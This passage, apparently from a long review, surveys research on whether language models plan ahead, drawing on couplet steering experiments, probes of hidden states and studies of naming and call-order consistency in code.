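The article test checks for planning only one word ahead. Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui all used couplets to test whether open models plan over a whole line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to.

Maar and colleagues chose ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They built steering vectors from the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes, for example "-ick" and "-ain". They then added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, and most used the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

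They also tested whether the words before the rhyme lead to it. They deleted the last word of the second line the model had written, removed the first line so that nothing showed a rhyme was needed, and asked the model to finish. One of the lines began, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had originally ended in "trick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit "trick", they should still lead to it. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably.

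Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion when they tested Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of line one and inserted those of another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so the features did control the last word in those cases.

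To test whether the model had adapted the rest of the line to the new rhyme, the researchers kept steering it towards that rhyme and asked it to finish two versions of line two, the original and the one it had written under steering. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so there was little sign that it had written the steered line towards that rhyme.

The features they traced suggest why. The model starts the second line without much of a plan. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of the line become active and cause the model to retrieve the sound it needs from the end of line one. A few couplets also had features for a specific upcoming word. When the researchers activated these during simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often, though still in a minority of cases,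 and the effect was sensitive to how strongly the researchers activated the features.

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. Within Gemma-3, the probes' advantage at the line break over the first word of line two rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

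They then replaced hidden states in one couplet with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line used the other couplet's rhyme. The table gives the percentages for five of the models, with the states in all layers replaced at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
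| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information stored at the line break to choose its rhyme. Replacing a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of its lines. The last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break took over around layer 30. Five attention heads, small units that move information between positions, carried almost all of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Passing the other couplet's rhyme through just these five heads made the model switch rhymes 57 percent of the time, while using random sets of heads had no effect.

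The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. A second method, steering with average differences from a much larger set of lines, gave the same pattern for the largest model of each family, with rates of 85 to 95 percent at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. The contrast with the other models is therefore reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

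### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues' measurements agree with Ma and Rui's wherever they overlap, although Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and Ma and Rui find a causally active plan at the line break in one of 14 models. In both studies, changing the last word's hidden state works in nearly all but the smallest models, and changing the line break's hidden state works in Gemma-3-27B but in no Qwen3 or Llama model. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, the other model in which the line break mattered.

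Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui about what counts as a plan. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and researchers alter the hidden state at that word so that it resembles "pain". This is close to editing the prompt. Even a model that doesn't compute the rhyme until the end of line two would then retrieve something like "pain" and rhyme with it. Maar and colleagues count the change in rhyme as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as a model that keeps referring back to the rhyming word. Ma and Rui's reading is safer here, because steering at the last word of line one can't distinguish a plan from a late lookup.

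An intervention at the line break is more telling because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have computed any rhyme information there or moved it from elsewhere. A negative result there proves less, because the model can attend to the last word of line one as it writes each word of line two, letting the rhyme shape all of them without storing anything at the line break. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the model still planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to either the last word of line one or the line break. It failed only when they blocked both.

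Ma and Rui also counted only the final rhyme, so their experiment doesn't show whether the words leading up to it changed. The other two teams tested this and got different answers, but they used different comparisons. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line without its context leads to its rhyme more often than chance. A line's last two or three words can be enough to pass this test. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line did, with the first line still in view and the steering still on. This is a harder test, and they ran it only on Qwen-3, a model family that didn't use the line break in either of the other studies.

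All three sets of results support the fairly modest claim that a model's internal state at the end of line one determines the rhyme at the end of line two, and that this control is stronger in larger models. The results also partly agree on timing. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that were largely responsible for carrying the rhyme forward, and these mostly affected the choice of words near the end of the line. The Qwen-3 features also start to retrieve the rhyme partway through. Many open models therefore seem to steer towards a sound during the last few words, without having chosen a word at the start.

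The strongest evidence that a model picks a specific word to end a line before writing the line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues tested for this in open models by steering them towards "light" or "night" at the line break. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller effect than steering towards a rhyme in general. They suspect that only larger models plan for a particular word.

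### Beyond rhymes and articles

In rhymes and articles, a later word has to meet a condition that the model can identify in advance, which isn't true of most text. As a control, Ma and Rui let three large models continue passages from a general collection of text, and trained probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing the most common tokens, at any layer.

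In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes did far better. So the models hold information about a word that far ahead when the task requires it, though there is no sign that they routinely choose words eight tokens ahead.

The control also has limits. Each probe read one hidden state, so it would miss information spread over several positions, and it could detect only linear patterns. The probes tested only for exact tokens, but a model could represent what the next sentence will be about before its wording is settled. A plan for a whole answer would more likely take that form.

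In small models trained from scratch, how far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on strings from an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar models, the computation before the first output token was related mainly to the next few tokens. In the path models, it held a good deal of information about later tokens, even with ordinary next-token training. These correlations don't show that the models used the information to choose the first token.

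The closest parallel to the shop function is the choice between "a" and "an". The choice between `{}` and `[]` on line 1 depends on how line 40 looks things up, much as "an" depends on "accountant". But "accountant" is the next word, while line 40 is several hundred tokens away. In code, the longest dependence with convincing causal evidence spans eight tokens, from a comma that Gemma-2-2B writes to the "1" it leads to.

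## Do models hold a plan of a whole answer before they begin?

Ma and Rui used probes on ordinary text to look for exact tokens. Other researchers have tried to predict broader properties of an answer, such as its length, subject or conclusion, from hidden states that the model computed before writing the answer.

### Predicting an answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six properties:

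- the length of the answer;
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem;
- the animal that the model introduces into a story;
- the option it picks in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation;
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth.

They let each model write its answers by always taking the most probable token, recorded the property, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict it from the hidden states at the prompt. In the story task, one model read the first line of a story about a car named Dependable, had to add one sentence with a new animal, and wrote about "a chatty parrot". Before the model had written anything, the probe had to pick out of four animals the one it would write about.

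In eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes beat random guessing on all six properties. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in models trained to follow instructions, and more weakly in the versions without that training. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less well. Within each of four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, the probes predicted better on larger models. The probes also predicted the length of a model's answer much better than the model itself did when asked to estimate it.

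Much of this could come from the prompt. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a few paragraphs, and a reader could guess that without seeing any hidden states. Similarly, a probe that recognises a very hard question can predict that the model will get it wrong. Beating random guessing therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a representation of the answer rather than of the question. Two of the tasks also had short answers, with the animal or the chosen option appearing within about a sentence.

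Hanna and Ameisen object that Dong and colleagues equate successful probing with planning, although probes would succeed just as well on a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the model planned to write "parrot" only if an early representation of the parrot caused the model to write that word and also shaped the preceding words, perhaps including "chatty". Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states they probed influence the answer.

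They also applied the probes for the animal, and for the correctness of answers to medical questions, at later points in the text. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an outline, then focus on the immediate text, and later represent the whole answer more clearly again. But they trained these probes on hidden states from the prompt, so accuracy may have dropped in the middle only because the same information is encoded differently there.

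### The next paragraph

Predicting the text itself is harder than predicting one property of it. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from the hidden states at the blank line before them. They tried two methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The first copies those hidden states into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue. The second trains a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that summarises the coming paragraph, and a separate network turns that vector into text.

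They then measured how similar each result was to the paragraph the model had actually written. The table shows the average scores, where 1 is the highest possible.

| How the comparison paragraph was produced | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Model continues from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Model continues from the copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Model sees only the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
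| Linear map to a summary vector | 0.55 |
| Model rewrites the paragraph with all the earlier text in view | 0.82 |

So the hidden states at the blank line are about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph. They capture its subject better than its details. A second language model judged that 76 percent of the paragraphs from the linear map were at least in a related subject area, compared with 4 percent from an empty prompt. Only 3 percent of the linear map's paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original. Copying the hidden states recovered such details in 15 percent of cases, and rewriting with the earlier text available did so in 79 percent. Some match in subject would occur without a plan, because a paragraph usually has the same general subject as the text before it.

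The team also looked for an outline of the complete answer at the end of the prompt. They had a larger model summarise each finished answer in bullet points, and trained a linear map to predict the summary. The predicted summary matched the answer's subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but shared even basic details in only 24 percent. Since the prompt usually gives the subject, this is weak evidence of an outline. Either a model this small doesn't form an outline, or a linear map can't read it.

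In a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next paragraph appears. They used 20 pairs of topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, copied hidden states from tokens around the blank line between the paragraphs, and generated text from them. The text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states before the blank line, 0.48 for states at it, and 0.65 for states after it. A hidden state in the middle of a paragraph mainly supports finishing that paragraph, so the method could miss a weaker representation of the next one. Still, the jump suggests that the model works out or looks up the next topic when it reaches the blank line.

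### Does the model know where its reasoning will end?

Xu and colleagues probed models that reason in writing before they answer, so they had much longer texts to predict. For each layer, they trained a small network to convert a hidden state into a form that the model's own output layer can turn into token probabilities. They used these networks to predict the final answer and the next eight tokens, and a similar network to predict the length of the reasoning.

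Their 12 datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics, logic puzzles and three artificial tasks that require many explicit steps. The main model was Qwen3-32B. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the tasks by reinforcement learning. Its reasoning was more regular than Qwen3's and much shorter, at roughly 1,000 characters compared with more than 10,000. They treat this model as an upper bound because, if models plan their reasoning, the plan should be easiest to find there.

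In one artificial task, Parity, the model must say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without written reasoning, both models did little better than guessing. When they reasoned, they went through the sequence and kept a count. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, where guessing gives 0.5. Right after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3.

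When the probability was still 0.51, the model needed only one more digit, which was in the prompt. A model that looked one step ahead could have worked out the answer. The same thing happened in Cycle, a task where a list of one-way links forms either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to determine whether two points are on the same loop. The probe couldn't predict the answer until the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

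This is good evidence that the models didn't know the result in advance, but weaker evidence that they had no plan. A person about to count the eights in a long number knows what to do but not whether the total will be even. The predictions of length and of coming tokens are closer to a test for a plan, because they concern the course of the reasoning rather than its result.

A probe of the hidden states at the start of the reasoning gave unreliable estimates of its total length on most tasks. It did better on Parity and on a task that asks for the largest sum obtainable from part of a list, because the length of the reasoning in both grows with the length of the input, which the model can see. On Cycle, the length depends on the distance between the two points, and the probe predicted it badly. When the probe predicted upcoming tokens in the trained model, the correct token was among its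 top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but accuracy declined for later ones. Accuracy held up better on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Predictions for Qwen3 were much less accurate.

Xu and colleagues attribute the success on Parity to a shortcut. I think they are probably right, but probing can't distinguish a shortcut from a real plan to count digit by digit, because such a plan would also depend on the length of the input.

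On easier questions, the probe could often predict the final answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. This was clearest on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that Dong and colleagues also used, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On nearly all tasks, however, the early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond without reasoning, and far less accurate than its answer after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early prediction is a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than the result of reasoning the model has already done internally.

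The rough impression is still useful. When the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3 answer immediately. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2 percent of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4 percent of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

### How far ahead, and along how many branches

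*Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses groups of hidden states into codes from a fixed list, rather than training a network to predict the answer. It then counts how often each pair of codes occurs together to calculate their mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Because the codes discard much of the detail, these values are meaningful only in comparison with others from the same experiment.

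One code summarises all the computation on the prompt, and another summarises the state from which the model chooses a given later token. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the prompt's code carried about one fifth as much information about the tenth token after the first as it did about the first. In path-finding models, by contrast, when the path had two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's code carried more information about the second node than about the first, which would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal. With four nodes in between, the information stayed comparatively high along the whole path.

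Multi-token prediction raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60 to 85 percent but changed the pattern only slightly. So how far ahead the models computed depended more on the task than on the training objective.

The researchers also tested whether a model keeps information about a correct answer that it doesn't give. Each graph had two correct paths and one false path, with no shared nodes between start and goal. Using only graphs where the model had given one correct path, they compared how much information the prompt's code contained about the other correct path and about the false one. On short paths, ordinary models had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the false one. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, or 1.82 with multi-token prediction.

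The authors call this branch awareness. A network that works backwards from the goal would pass through nodes on both correct paths before it settled on one, so traces of the unused path could be a by-product of the search rather than evidence that the model compares the two routes and chooses between them.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that hidden states contain information about a possible future, that the model actively works out that future, and that the information affects what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence. Sion tested only the first, and even that was hard to establish.

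In the experiments, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, chose between actions A and B in a small graph with rewards at the ends of its branches. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify a node two steps along the branch the model had not chosen. Each test used a pair of related graphs and counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. Sion fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on new graphs. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of pairs, slightly below the 2.8 percent expected from guessing. A simple predictor that used only features of the prompt's text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 percent.

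We can infer little about the model from this failure, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even nodes that the prompt named directly. An improved probe reached about 69 percent accuracy, but a control reached 82 percent without using any information about the unchosen branch. There were only two nodes at that depth, so the control identified the one on the chosen branch and picked the other. A probe could therefore appear to detect the unchosen branch when it was only using elimination.

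Sion then built pairs of graphs that differed in how the unchosen branch continued, while the model's choice and the hidden states representing the candidate nodes stayed the same. The probe could therefore no longer succeed by elimination. It identified the continuation of the chosen branch with 75.6 percent accuracy, so it was sensitive enough to read a continuation. On the unchosen branch, its accuracy was 52.1 percent, which was not statistically different from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on that branch was 70.3 percent when the prompt listed its rules in another order, which allowed the candidates' hidden states to differ too.

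Sion describes these later results as exploratory, and they come from one model and one kind of puzzle. They don't contradict the path-finding result, because Sion's unchosen branch was the worse option, not a second correct answer. They show that a probe can easily find a plan that isn't there or, if the probe is poor, miss a real plan. Studies that predict properties of answers need similar controls, especially a predictor that has the prompt but not the model's hidden states.

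### A task representation that comes and goes

Stronger evidence comes from moving a hidden state from one prompt to another. Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025).

Researchers wrote prompts with example questions and answers from which a model can infer a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They took the hidden state at the colon just before the answer and inserted it at the same place in a prompt with a new question and no examples. The model often still performed the task, so this one state contained enough information to specify it. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, states taken after more examples worked better.

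They then tried the other tokens that every example shared, such as the "Q" and the line break. Once the model had seen at least one full example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the model's internal state at any of these tokens. But moving those states to a prompt without examples almost never made the model perform the task. Information about the task was present nearly everywhere, but in a form that could direct the model's behaviour only just before the answer.

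When a longer answer repeated one operation, such as giving the opposites of three words in a row, one such state could be enough for the model to produce the whole answer. When the answer combined different operations, the state typically supported only the first, and representations of the later operations formed at the commas before those parts of the answer.

A model doesn't need to store the whole task at one point, because attention gives it access to the examples at every step. This fits the paragraph experiment, where information about the next topic became prominent only at the blank line. On two counting tasks, Li and colleagues moved the state from one layer at one token, which restored less than half the accuracy that the models had with examples. Those tasks may depend on information in several places.

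### Does the plan improve as the model writes?

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest instead that models do plan, but that early hidden states predict so little because the plan changes after the models start writing. They argue that training should teach models to plan whole sequences, since an ideal next-token predictor takes account of every complete text that could follow.

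Let s be a complete response and I the prompt. In simplified form, their model of planning is Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

The prior P(s) measures how typical a response s is for this kind of task, and P(I | s) measures how well s accounts for the particular prompt I. Prompts written by people differ slightly from the text a model produces itself, so the model is less certain which responses fit them. Because P(I | s) is then spread over many responses, the prior has more influence, and the first tokens lean towards what is typical. The model becomes more certain as it adds its own text to the context, and the plan shifts towards what the prompt requires and then settles. A hidden state from the beginning would therefore predict later tokens badly even if it did encode a plan.

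To test whether planning strengthens as a model writes, Yan and colleagues asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, always taking the most probable token. The researchers fitted regressions that predicted later guesses from hidden states. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three guesses, they improved as the sequence went on. Late in the sequence, hidden states explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in the Llama model's guesses and close to 100 percent in the Qwen model's.

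Repetition is a simpler possible explanation for this result. Small models that always take the most probable token often repeat themselves, and repeated numbers are easy to predict many tokens ahead, as in the 0, 2, 4, 6 case. The regressions also used thousands of hidden-state values to fit only 69 sequences, which can make a fit look better than it is.

The second experiment tested whether the model's first output is biased. The researchers showed each model 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked it to continue the list without being told the distribution. After it had produced 64 more, they gave it only its own numbers and asked it to continue again. If self-written context helps, the first number should be closer to the true average the second time. These are the average first numbers from Llama-3.1-8B:

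| True average | First number after real samples | First number after its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

The bias shrank a lot for true averages of 50, 10 and 0, and grew for 30 and −30. In Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. After a biased start, both models moved towards the right average as they continued, as the account predicts. But a model estimating an average from a list could also do this without planning the rest of the list.

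The account may be right that models are unlikely to have a settled plan when they begin an answer. But Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they read their own earlier mistakes, so conditioning on its own text can also make a model settle on the wrong course. Yan and colleagues tested only lists of numbers and say that results may differ for free text.

### How much of the whole task is there?

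There is evidence that models hold a plan in the weakest sense, meaning that their hidden states contain information about later text, for a fairly wide range of ordinary requests. Before the model starts answering, probes can recover the rough length of a short answer, its subject and, if the question is easy, often its conclusion. On Parity and Cycle, they can't recover the conclusion until the model has worked through the problem in writing.

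A plan in the stronger sense requires that information about later text change the text before it. The best evidence for this still comes from the studies of rhymes and articles, which concern single words. Li and colleagues showed that one hidden state can direct a complete short answer, but mostly when the answer applies one rule throughout. Their experiment doesn't show that later parts of an answer shape earlier ones.

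Evidence for planning in the full sense, where an outline of the complete output determines its first tokens, exists only for very small tasks. The clearest case is Bachmann and Nagarajan's path task with the answer hidden from the input. There is no comparable evidence for a large model writing an essay or a program. To show this for the shop function, a researcher would have to find a hidden state at the end of the request that encodes, for example, that the code will handle refunds before currencies. Changing that state should then reverse the order of the two parts and change any earlier lines that prepare for them.

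## Do left-to-right models keep names and dependencies consistent in long code?

Code offers a way to test overall consistency without looking inside the model. A program that names a variable `totals` on line 1 and refers to it as `total` on line 40 will crash or fail to compile, whereas readers of a story may overlook a character whose eyes change colour between chapters.

To keep code consistent, a model mostly needs to look back at what it has written, for example to match a closing brace on line 500 with an opening brace on line 10. Imports, the lines that load libraries, are harder because they come at the top of a file, so a left-to-right model lists them before it has written the code that needs them. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam, 2026) uses both examples in its argument against left-to-right models for programming.

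A call to a function defined further down the file is an intermediate case. Suppose line 12 of the shop function converts foreign currencies with `convert(amount, currency)`, and `convert` is defined on line 60, an order many languages allow. The model chooses the function's name and inputs on line 12, and on line 60 it can look back and write a definition that fits. But if the conversion needs something else, such as the date of the order, the model can't go back and add it to line 12 while generating the same text. It might use today's exchange rate instead, which would give a wrong total and no error message.

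### Renaming one variable in many places

The most direct comparison of left-to-right and any-order models on consistent naming is *CoReFusion* (Huang, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. It uses RefineID, a dataset of 1,000 renamings that programmers made in public Java projects. In each file, a blank replaces each occurrence of the renamed variable, and the model has to fill the blanks with the name the programmer chose. The median file has four blanks and one file has 175. An answer counts as an exact match only if every blank is right.

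Two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, DreamCoder and DiffuCoder, reached 33.2 and 31.1 percent. Diffusion models can fill all the blanks together over several passes. The best of the 19 other models, CodeT5+ 16B, reached 23.5 percent. It reads the text on both sides of a blank, then writes the name from left to right. The best ordinary left-to-right models, two sizes of CodeLlama, reached 20.2 percent using fill-in-the-middle, which rearranges the text so that the model reads both sides of a blank before filling it.

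Exact match is a strict standard, because a variable can have several good names. With a language model grading whether each answer was acceptable, 66.2 percent of DreamCoder's answers passed, compared with at most 33.5 percent for any ordinary left-to-right model.

The difference depends heavily on the number of blanks. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Model | 1 blank | 2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11 or more |
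|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder-7B (diffusion) | 65.2 | 32.5 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 56.5 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B (left-to-right) | 73.9 | 37.4 | 18.9 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (left-to-right) | 73.9 | 31.5 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B (left-to-right) | 69.6 | 30.0 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |

Left-to-right models did best on files with one blank, but there were only 23 such files, and CodeLlama's lead over DreamCoder was 17 files to 15. The diffusion models led on files with three or more blanks, and their lead grew with the number of blanks.

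### Is the order of writing to blame?

In the experiment, the program inserted each answer into the file before asking for the next one, so at the second blank the model could read the name it had just written and repeat it. This contradicts Huang's explanation of the gap, that a left-to-right model fills one blank at a time and so a name it chooses in one place cannot inform its choice in another. The model couldn't revise the first name after reaching the last blank, but the names can agree without revision.

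The left-to-right scores are surprisingly low for a task that is mostly copying. Suppose a model gets the first name right 35 percent of the time, roughly the diffusion models' score on files with many blanks. If it then gets 11.6 percent exact matches on files with eight blanks, it is repeating the name correctly only about 85 percent of the time at each of the other seven. Language models normally copy a visible name far more reliably than that.

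The leftover blanks may be part of the problem. While a left-to-right model fills the first of eight blanks, the other seven remain in the file as placeholder text, which is rare in ordinary code. Diffusion models are trained on text full of blanks. This would also fit the left-to-right models' good results on files with one blank, where no placeholders remain.

The setup also gave the diffusion models, but not the left-to-right models, a hint about the length of each name. Each blank consisted of two tokens, a number Huang chose after trying one to five on the same 1,000 files. About 77 percent of the correct names are one or two tokens long. With five tokens per blank, DreamCoder's score fell to 15.6 percent and DiffuCoder's to 13.6, both below CodeLlama's. However, two-token blanks also kept the diffusion models from writing names that needed three tokens or more.

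Another result in the thesis suggests that most of a diffusion model's score doesn't come from choosing a name in one place and copying it to the others. DiffuCoder scored 31.0 percent with 64 passes over the file and 26.2 percent with a single pass. In a single pass, the model fills all the blanks at once, so it can't use the word it has chosen for one blank when it fills another. Information can still pass between the blanks' hidden states, and the same surrounding code may lead the model to the same name at each blank.

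Two simple changes would separate the effect of the procedure from that of the architecture. A program could ask the left-to-right model for the name once and insert it everywhere. Huang notes that programming editors already apply a rename consistently but lack a tool that proposes a good name. Or the model could rewrite the whole file, choosing a name at the first occurrence and copying it from then on. The thesis tests neither, so its results are evidence against using these models to fill many blanks one by one, but they don't establish that a model writing a file from start to finish would use a name inconsistently.

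### Many names at once

Huang tested diffusion models on code in which blanks marked every occurrence of the target variable and the other variables' names had been replaced with meaningless letters such as `a` and `b`. DiffuCoder's exact match was 3.1 percent and DreamCoder's was 4.1. Of DiffuCoder's 928 wrong answers that Huang analysed, 71.3 percent were strings of one or two lowercase letters, like the names around them. The thesis's abstract describes this result as a drop to about 3 percent when diffusion models have to find the places to rename by themselves, but the blanks already marked those places.

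When blanks replaced the other names too, accuracy on the target variable rose to 12.2 and 13.9 percent, so misleading names hurt the models more than missing ones. The more names a model had to supply, the fewer it got right, and in files with more than 100 variables it recovered 2.6 percent of them on average. These experiments show that diffusion models also imitate poor text they are given, much as the left-to-right models of Sinha and colleagues continued a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Huang ran no left-to-right models in the experiments, so we can't tell from them which kind of model handles several names better.

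Many of the errors probably have little to do with consistency, because a model that keeps its names consistent still fails the test if it picks a different name from the programmer's. Huang compared how highly DiffuCoder ranked the programmer's name and a bad one such as `tmp` at the same position. The model ranked good generic names like `result` well above the bad ones. But when the programmer had chosen a name specific to the project, such as `decodedCapacity`, the model ranked the bad name about 15 times higher than the programmer's.

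Huang also ran DiffuCoder on pairs of files, one with a bad name and one with the programmer's own name. The hidden states for the two names became more alike in the last third of the layers and the last third of the passes. Huang concludes that the model recognises a bad name only late, after it has chosen most of the text. This is doubtful, because growing similarity between the states is not an obvious sign that the model is telling the names apart.

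Two other 2026 studies examined names in code that language models wrote or helped to write. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) found that models often mix languages when a prompt isn't in English. In one setting, Claude combined English and Italian names in 58 percent of cases. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared public code repositories with and without signs of language-model use. The repositories with such signs had longer names on average and followed each programming language's usual conventions more closely. Both studies measured naming style, and neither measured whether each name stays the same at every use. Mixing languages doesn't stop a program from running if its names are consistent in that way.

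### Calling a function that comes later

*Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (Assogba and Ren, 2024) tested whether models can follow calls between functions in code they are reading. The model received a long stretch of Python that ended in an unfinished line, `assert key() ==`, and had to supply the string that `key` returns. In the simplest version, `key` returned the string directly. In a two-step version, `key` called a second function, `value`, which returned the string. Harder versions added another call or joined two strings.

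The real function names were random characters, so the models couldn't get the answers from code in their training data. Unrelated functions, including up to five decoys of the same form, filled the prompt to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The score was the chance that at least one of three attempts was right.

Scores depended a lot on the order of the two functions. The next table gives scores on the two-step task at 4,000 tokens with five decoys. In the last column, the call comes before the function it refers to.

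| Model | `value` first, then `key` (%) | `key` first, then `value` (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-7B | 87.2 | 34.1 |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 82.3 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 93.6 |

StarCoderBase-7B lost more than half its score. GPT-4o lost only five points, but its loss grew to 12.3 points at 8,000 tokens. Both prompts contain the same information, and a compiler would handle them equally well.

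Causal attention is a plausible explanation. If `value` comes first, the model has already processed the string when it reaches the call inside `key`, so it can store the string in the hidden states there. On the last line, a single lookup of `key` then gives the answer. If `key` comes first, the hidden states at the call can't contain the string, because attention doesn't reach later text. On the last line, the model may then have to look up `key`, find that it calls `value`, and look up `value`, all within the fixed number of layers it has for one token.

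Assogba and Ren offer causal attention only as a hypothesis, but the results of their next experiment are consistent with it. They added a comment above each function describing its place in the chain of calls. On the three-step task, average accuracy across all models rose from 46.9 percent to 55.3 percent when the comments listed the functions each function calls, to 74.2 percent when they listed its callers, and to 76.8 percent when they listed both. Listing the callers puts the name `key` right next to the string the model needs, so the model can find the string without following the calls.

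Some results on the three-step task fit this pattern less well. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini scored 39.4 percent when every function came before the one that called it, and 50.4 percent when every function came after it. The order clearly affects the score, but other factors do too.

The experiment tests how well models read code when they have to answer at once. This makes the task harder, because they can't use a chain of thought to write down that `key` calls `value` and then look up `value` as a separate step. A coding agent can also open the same file twice. When it reads the second copy, the whole first copy comes before it in the context, so attention can connect each call to its definition regardless of their order in the file.

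Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B failed for a different reason. To save computation, each of their layers attends only to about the last 4,000 tokens. With 8,000-token prompts, they couldn't complete even the one-step task when `key` was more than about 4,000 tokens back. Most of the other models did nearly as well on the one-step task with longer prompts. These two models' failure comes from their limited attention window, which left-to-right generation doesn't require.

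### Longer inputs

*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three diffusion models with one left-to-right model as the amount of code in the prompt grew. In the RepoQA benchmark, a model reads part of a software project and an English description of a function, then has to reproduce that function. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

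| Model | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat (left-to-right) | 61.2 | 46.2 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 (diffusion) | 57.2 | 33.2 | 30.7 | 14.8 |
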